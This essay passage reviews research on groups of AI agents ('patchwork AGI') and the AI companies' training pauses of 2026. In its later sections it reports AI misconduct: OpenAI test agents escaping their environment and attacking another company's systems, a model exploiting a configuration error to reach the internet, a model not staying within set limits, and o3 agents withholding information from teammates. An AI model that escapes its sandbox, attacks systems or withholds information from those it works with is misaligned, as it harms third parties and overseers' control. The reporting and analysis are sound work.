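The proposal's example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs code to look for trends, and A writes the summary. Suppose the filings show revenue of 200, 220 and 250 million dollars over three years, and profits of 10, 13.2 and 17.5 million. C extracts these six figures, D calculates profit margins of 5, 6 and 7 per cent, and A reports a steady improvement. But if C misreads 17.5 as 1.75, D will correctly calculate a final margin of 0.7 per cent, and A will report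 a collapse unless it checks the figure against the news B found.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that this system can do financial analysis although none of its members can. That is true of the members they describe, but B, C and D can't do it mainly because they lack tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could attempt the whole report, so the group matters only if it does better than that agent would.

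The paper suggests identifying a patchwork AGI by checking whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. It presents patchwork AGI as a future possibility and doesn't claim that any existing network passes this test. A network in which people do some of the narrow jobs would still count in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives. Elsewhere, though, the paper predicts that people will mainly direct the agents and check their work.

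### The comparison with firms and research institutes

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, extend the idea to superintelligence (ASI). They describe four routes to it: scaling up AGI, inventing new kinds of AI, using AI to improve AI, and forming large groups of agents. They compare such a group to a research institute, which can work on problems that span too many disciplines for any one polymath. Agents might also form fully automated companies, or trade in a market whose prices combine the decisions of participants who each know only their own business.

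They set a high standard for superintelligence. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. A group that only did better than its cleverest member would fall far short. This route also starts from agents that each already match a typical human, so the network would have to amplify general intelligence but not create it.

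Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why groups of AI agents might outgrow human organisations. Engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting aims.

But copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge, as Moltbook's agents probably did, whereas a hospital's surgeons, pharmacists and anaesthetists spent years learning different things. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since it may be just a prompt assigning a role to a general model. They think the gains from grouping agents often come from working in parallel. They leave open how far a group of identical models can achieve more than its members could separately.

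### Why coordination gets expensive

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each agent has n − 1 possible partners and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Ten agents make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and ten thousand make almost 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) treats this number as an upper limit, because not every pair needs to talk. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, in which he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

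If ten thousand workers report only to a coordinator, the number of links falls to ten thousand. But at 200 words a report, the coordinator has to read two million words every round. Layers of managers would spread out the reading. With one manager for every ten agents, the group needs 1,111 managers (1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1), and a message between workers in distant branches passes through seven of them. If each manager summarises it, a lot of detail may be lost.

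Markets need even less communication. A cotton merchant in New York could act on the Liverpool price without knowing the stocks and orders of every mill in Lancashire. This works well when buyers can learn most of what they need from a price and a short description, but less well when agents share a piece of software, because a small change by one agent can break what another has just written.

Wu and colleagues counted the tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) used by groups of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Average use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while total use kept rising with group size. This doesn't show that eight agents build the best software. The average is also a weak measure, because adding an agent that does nothing lowers it.

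They then tested a team with a coordinator and fixed roles on five applications. The team completed 85.7 per cent of the required work, compared with 82.0 per cent for Claude Code, the single agent they used for comparison. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. With only five applications, the difference in quality could easily be due to chance.

### Groups and single agents on the same budget

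Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the comparison needed for the financial example. They gave groups and single agents the same tools and about the same total computing, so a single agent could think for longer than any one member of a group. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six kinds of task and five structures. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

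One structure was a single agent, and the other four were groups. In independent groups, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised groups, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised groups, agents debated one another. Hybrid groups had both an orchestrator and direct messages between members. In the table, a change of +80.8 per cent means the group's success rate was 1.808 times the single agent's.

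| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best group structure | Change with the worst group structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

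Tomašev and colleagues chose a good example in financial analysis. Centralised groups raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent, because agents could look into news, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. Still, this was a large improvement in an ability that a single agent already had.

A Minecraft test shows how a group of agents can do worse than a single agent. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The agents' messages to each other used up computing power that the group needed for reasoning.

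The average change across all tasks and group structures was a loss of 0.3 per cent, but results varied so much that this average is not very informative. Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Office work was a partial exception, since decentralised groups gained slightly. The software-repair and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so small differences on those tasks don't mean much.

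Agents made fewer factual errors when they checked one another's work. Groups with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7 per cent fewer than single agents on average, while independent groups made 4.6 per cent more. But extra communication could also lead to misunderstandings and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent in hybrid groups, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised ones.

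Kim and colleagues also tried groups of up to nine with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The number of turns, T, grew faster than the number of agents, n, roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents, the formula gives about 157 turns, whereas a single agent averaged 7.2. If the usual budget of 4,800 tokens were split evenly among those 157 turns, each would get about 31 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The formula comes from smaller groups and may not hold for ten, but it shows how a growing group can use up a fixed budget on conversation.

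### Copies that talk, and copies that don't share

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of up to eight copies of one model. They used large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and gave each copy its own personality and field of expertise in a prompt. The copies took turns speaking for three rounds, and each read all the earlier messages before its turn. The amount of reading therefore grows faster than the number of messages. Two copies produce 6 messages and do 15 readings of earlier messages in total, while eight copies produce 24 messages and do 276 readings.

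Groups of the small models consistently did no better than a single agent. With the large models, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the group grew. In algebra, groups of the large Qwen model got 60.8 per cent of answers right with two agents, 72.5 per cent with four and 64.7 per cent with eight. The researchers padded the conversations in this test with neutral text to make them all the same length, which suggests that length alone didn't cause the decline. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so four agents got just six more answers right out of 51 than two agents did. In philosophy, one model's accuracy fell and then partly recovered in larger groups, which the researchers attribute to a majority of agents outvoting earlier mistakes.

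Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made cooperation as easy as they could. They divided a hundred pieces of information among ten copies of a model and gave each copy tasks that required four of the pieces. A public directory showed which copy held each piece. Asking and sharing cost nothing, and they instructed every copy to maximise the group's total earnings. In 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked for what it needed and shared when asked completed 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many, OpenAI's o3-mini 50 per cent, and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent.

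To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95 per cent when the system answered every request automatically, but only 15 per cent when the system made the requests and the agents had to answer them. The researchers conclude that o3's agents were withholding information, and report that the private notes of badly performing agents contained explicit reasons for doing so.

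The results for o3-mini make this explanation less certain. Its agents answered about 95 per cent of requests when they wrote the requests themselves, but completed only 17 per cent of the possible tasks when the system wrote the requests. Perhaps the agents couldn't cope with so many automatic requests.

Clear instructions about when to ask, share and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task, and a small payment for sharing helped models that withheld information.

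*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that most models did worse at mazes when two copies each saw half of the maze than when one copy saw all of it. The o3 model established what its words referred to, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did not. Both could solve mazes alone, but their results when collaborating were very different. A model that cooperates badly on one task may do much better on another.

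### More agents and better models

Defenders of the collective route can fairly reply that these tests used small groups of models that are no longer the best available. Kim and colleagues note that their agents had to put all their reasoning into words. Models that passed their internal states directly to one another might communicate much more efficiently, which could change how performance depends on group size.

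Some recent results support the reply. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents running on a small Qwen 3.5 model coordinated through a shared workspace. Going from one agent to sixteen raised the success rate from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent on the web-research test where Kim's best groups had improved only slightly. But in software repair, improvement stopped after eight agents, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

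*Agensh* (2026) reports tests with far larger groups. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce existing programs, and the researchers measured what share of software tests the reproduced programs passed.

| Number of agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
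| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another, was the only program tested with up to 1,024 agents. These results show that performance need not decline after a handful of agents, but the groups had the same amount of time as the single agent, not the same amount of computing. In six hours, 128 agents can do up to 128 times as much work as one, but they passed about one and a half times as many tests. Increasing the group from 128 to 1,024 agents raised the share of tests passed by only four percentage points.

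The network forecast assumes that computing will keep growing, so it matters whether groups of agents can make good use of more computing power. They evidently can, but the returns diminish quickly, perhaps partly because agents duplicate one another's ideas and mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a group contribute independent evidence. By a standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, if the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, ten agents provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand only as much as 2.0.

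Using different models should reduce the duplication, and patchwork AGI depends on agents being different. *MoCo* (2026), which presents a software library for combining models, reports that most methods of combining them beat a model working alone in 61.0 per cent of cases on average, and that combined systems solved some problems that single models struggled with. Kim and colleagues had less success in a small trial with 13 mixed groups. Centralised mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups using only the strong model, while decentralised ones gained 2.0 points. But they mixed general-purpose models rather than agents trained for different jobs, so the central idea of the patchwork still hasn't been properly tested.

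Better models may follow protocols more reliably, but they might also reduce the need for groups. If a model succeeds more often alone, collaboration has less to add. A financial analyst with one much better agent might not want to pay for four.

### How much the network contributes

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes what may be the most impressive group effort so far, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that produced the proof had about ten thousand agents running at once. Researchers did part of the coordination by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing ideas from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell from the result how much the connections between agents contributed.

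Agents can also organise themselves. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without being asked to. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes how the agents shared discoveries on a message board they had created. But coordination doesn't make a group superintelligent, just as organising a protest doesn't make hundreds of people better at mathematics.

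Unlike Vinge's paper, the patchwork proposal supplies a mechanism. Agents pass requests, partial results and prices along the links and use this information to decide what to do next. In the financial tests, the right links nearly doubled the success rate on the same budget, so the connections themselves can add ability.

Most of the ability still comes from the trained models. Small models gained nothing from conversation in the tests by Li and colleagues, and even a well-designed workspace stopped helping with software repair after eight agents. Engineers had also designed the connections that worked best.

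A general-purpose patchwork would also have to organise itself differently for different jobs. Financial analysis went best with an orchestrator, web research with a debate, and Minecraft with a single agent. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the held-back test combinations, so the choice is partly predictable for familiar kinds of work. For unfamiliar work, an orchestrator would have to understand the problem well enough to divide it up and recognise a bad answer, so it would need much of the general ability that the patchwork is supposed to provide.

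A market could spread that burden by letting agents compete for jobs and build reputations. But buyers would still have to judge the results, and an agent's reputation for good financial reports is little help in judging its proofs or medical diagnoses. Nobody has yet shown a network of specialised agents that handles this across the full range of human work, let alone far better than people do.

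## The training pauses of 2026 and whether the momentum can be stopped

Developers will have many more chances to build a patchwork AGI if computing keeps growing, and the second step of the forecast is that nothing is likely to stop that growth. In the second half of 2026, two leading AI companies stopped some of their training, which makes this step easier to test than when Vinge and Kurzweil wrote.

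### The "will of the universe"

The boldest recent defence of the step comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that formed on Twitter in 2022 and whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) sets out the movement's physics. Both names are pseudonyms, and Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

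Jezos and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They claim that futures are exponentially more likely if matter in them captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). Living things do this, and more copies do it faster, so they argue that life evolves to replicate and that intelligence helps it find resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the useful ones. They say this process tends towards a "technocapital singularity", and they want people to have faith in it and follow the "will of the universe". They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist.

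*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places the thermodynamic claim at the core of the movement, so it matters how much the physics implies. For a process in surroundings at temperature T, a basic result in this field is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT).

P(forward) is the probability that the process follows a particular path from its starting point, P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces that path exactly from the end, Q is the heat it releases and k is a constant of nature. If Q is 10 times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This helps to explain why some changes almost never reverse. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, so it can't show that a world with more data centres is more likely than a world with fewer.

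The formula also can't be used to predict how fast anything will happen. Burning paper releases a lot of heat, and ash never turns back into paper, yet a library can preserve a book for five hundred years by keeping it away from flames. A fire in the library would turn a great deal of free energy into entropy without making anything more intelligent.

Even if physics favoured a certain future, people might have good reasons to resist it. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because he believes the universe wills that the patient's nutrients return to the ecosystem.

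The argument about markets is better. Jezos and bayeslord say that regulators work with simple models and incomplete information, so they can't steer something as complex as an economy, whereas competing firms can try many things and keep what works. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. If half of all firms stay the same size each year and half grow by 20 per cent, the average growth rate rises from 10 to about 10.9 per cent after a year, because the faster firms now make up more of the total. If the two rates were 9 and 11 per cent, the average would hardly change. But this selection favours any firm that grows, even one that does so by selling harmful products such as cigarettes.

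There is also a tension in wanting to speed up something inevitable. Jezos and bayeslord complain that over-regulation slows progress, so they evidently believe that governments can slow it. They reply that, on "sufficiently long timescales", a society that holds itself back will lose to one that adapts. This is close to Vinge's argument from competition and does not depend on thermodynamics. If it is right, people should be able to observe that a company that stops falls behind and has to start again or lose its place.

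### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents. More than 1,000 technology employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes that summer's "Pacing the Frontier" letter more cautiously, as a call to prepare for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

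OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The pause had lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models meant for release. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

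Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Twelve days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He said that pacing does not mean halting model training.

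OpenAI's second pause was wider, covering evaluations and much of the internal use of its most capable models as well as their training. It followed an incident in September in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set in tests.

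The American government was not asking for a pause. President Trump said on 26 September that the country would not be putting on brakes, and on 29 September the Associated Press reported, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), that he would not hold the industry back. That day he and six companies signed an accord on safety controls, but it was voluntary.

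Anthropic's longest delay came in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

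| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
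| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Even the last of these pauses was partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But the company also moved dozens of engineers from extending its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers could slow the company for longer than the pause.

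### Choice or momentum?

The pauses refute the strict form of the claim that progress drives itself. No law required them, and Anthropic's autumn delay didn't even follow an accident. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

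But the pauses also fit Hughes's account of technological momentum. The companies kept their staff, chips and customers, and OpenAI resumed as soon as it thought it had fixed the immediate problem. It may have been too optimistic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

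The pauses could have changed the growth of computing only slightly, according to a rough calculation. If the computing used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, delaying the whole trend by six weeks would leave the total 16 per cent lower on any given date, and delaying it by 11 days would leave it 4 per cent lower. The growth rate afterwards would be the same. No pause delayed the whole trend, because other companies carried on. If five developers did equal amounts of training and one stopped completely for six weeks, the year's total would fall by about 2 per cent.

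Anthropic's other new measure targets the growth rate. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. If a new model normally takes 120 days and work on it cannot begin until the previous one can be used for research, a 14-day wait cuts the number of generations in three years from about nine to eight. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, which would cut it to five or six. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. The effect of either rule would probably be smaller than these figures, since researchers can do other useful work while they wait.

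In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler points out that the comparison is imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. In November OpenAI was still complaining that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

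Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Only infeasibility supports step two of the forecast. He doesn't want to stop because he expects great benefits, thinks AI can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why the company would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

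The answer would help to show what is driving the growth. If the leading companies would accept a joint pause but not a solitary one, they are continuing because of rivalry, and a treaty with reliable inspection could remove much of that pressure. If they would refuse even a joint pause, they are continuing because they want to, and would have to be persuaded or compelled to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is very different from the e/acc view, though a company can endorse a future limit without giving up anything now.

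### Nuclear power and the reactors nobody ordered

American nuclear power is an example of an industry that lost its momentum. By the early 1970s it had manufacturers, trained engineers, government support and utilities that expected to need far more electricity. New orders then fell to almost nothing within two years.

According to federal energy statistics, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years combined. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders had collapsed four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for the decline.

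Slower growth in demand explains much of this. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to about 2.5 per cent a year, or only 28 per cent over ten years, leaving utilities with plans for power stations they no longer needed. Reactors also took longer to build and cost more than expected, and high interest rates made the delays very expensive. The accident then strengthened public opposition and led to stricter rules. The next reactors to be both ordered and completed were the two at Vogtle in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

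The industry still kept growing for years. Regulators issued no new operating licences for almost a year after Three Mile Island, a longer and broader pause than any in AI so far. They then resumed, and utilities finished many of the reactors they had begun. The number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled. Judged by its output in 1985, the industry's momentum would have seemed intact, although orders for new reactors had stopped long before.

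Spending on chips and new data centres, the AI equivalent of reactor orders, is rising fast, and the pauses have not visibly reduced it. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares on 19 November, but this was 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, so the sale doesn't show that investors are content with pauses.

The comparison suggests that a loss of customers would threaten AI's momentum more than a safety incident alone. But the comparison has limits. A reactor takes many years to build, and skilled suppliers leave the business when there are no orders, so a lapsed industry is hard to revive. An AI company that pauses for a month still has its data centre and can resume training the next day. American utilities mostly served their own regions, so one that cancelled a reactor didn't have to fear losing customers to a neighbour. The American halt also didn't end nuclear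 power elsewhere, and France built most of its reactors after 1979.

### How long a pause would have to be

Any deliberate pause that puts a company at a disadvantage is evidence against strict self-driven progress, and there were several in 2026. The e/acc version is harder to test, because its defenders can treat a pause of a few weeks as minor in a process that takes centuries. But if no pause of any length would count against it, it gives no guidance about the next ten years. Its market argument, that companies that stop must lose, can be tested sooner. That argument would look much weaker if a company stopped training for a year and then caught up with the leaders, or never resumed and kept most of its customers.

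The claim about momentum needs a tougher test, because brief pauses are consistent with it. A year without any larger training runs at the leading companies in both the United States and China would be strong evidence that the momentum had broken, especially if orders for chips and data centres also fell. A year makes sense as the threshold because Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a shorter American pause might only let Chinese developers catch up. In September he also hoped that slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two, and it would take almost nine six-week delays to gain one year.

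The cause of a stop would also matter. If the growth ended because investors ran out of money or power companies ran out of electricity, step two would be false, but that wouldn't show that a company or government can stop on purpose. If companies kept announcing pauses but restarted whenever a rival released a better model, even many pauses would be poor evidence of control.

Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. This is a small test of whether the momentum can be stopped. Outsiders will learn more if the company extends the delay while a competitor is pulling ahead than if it starts training on schedule.
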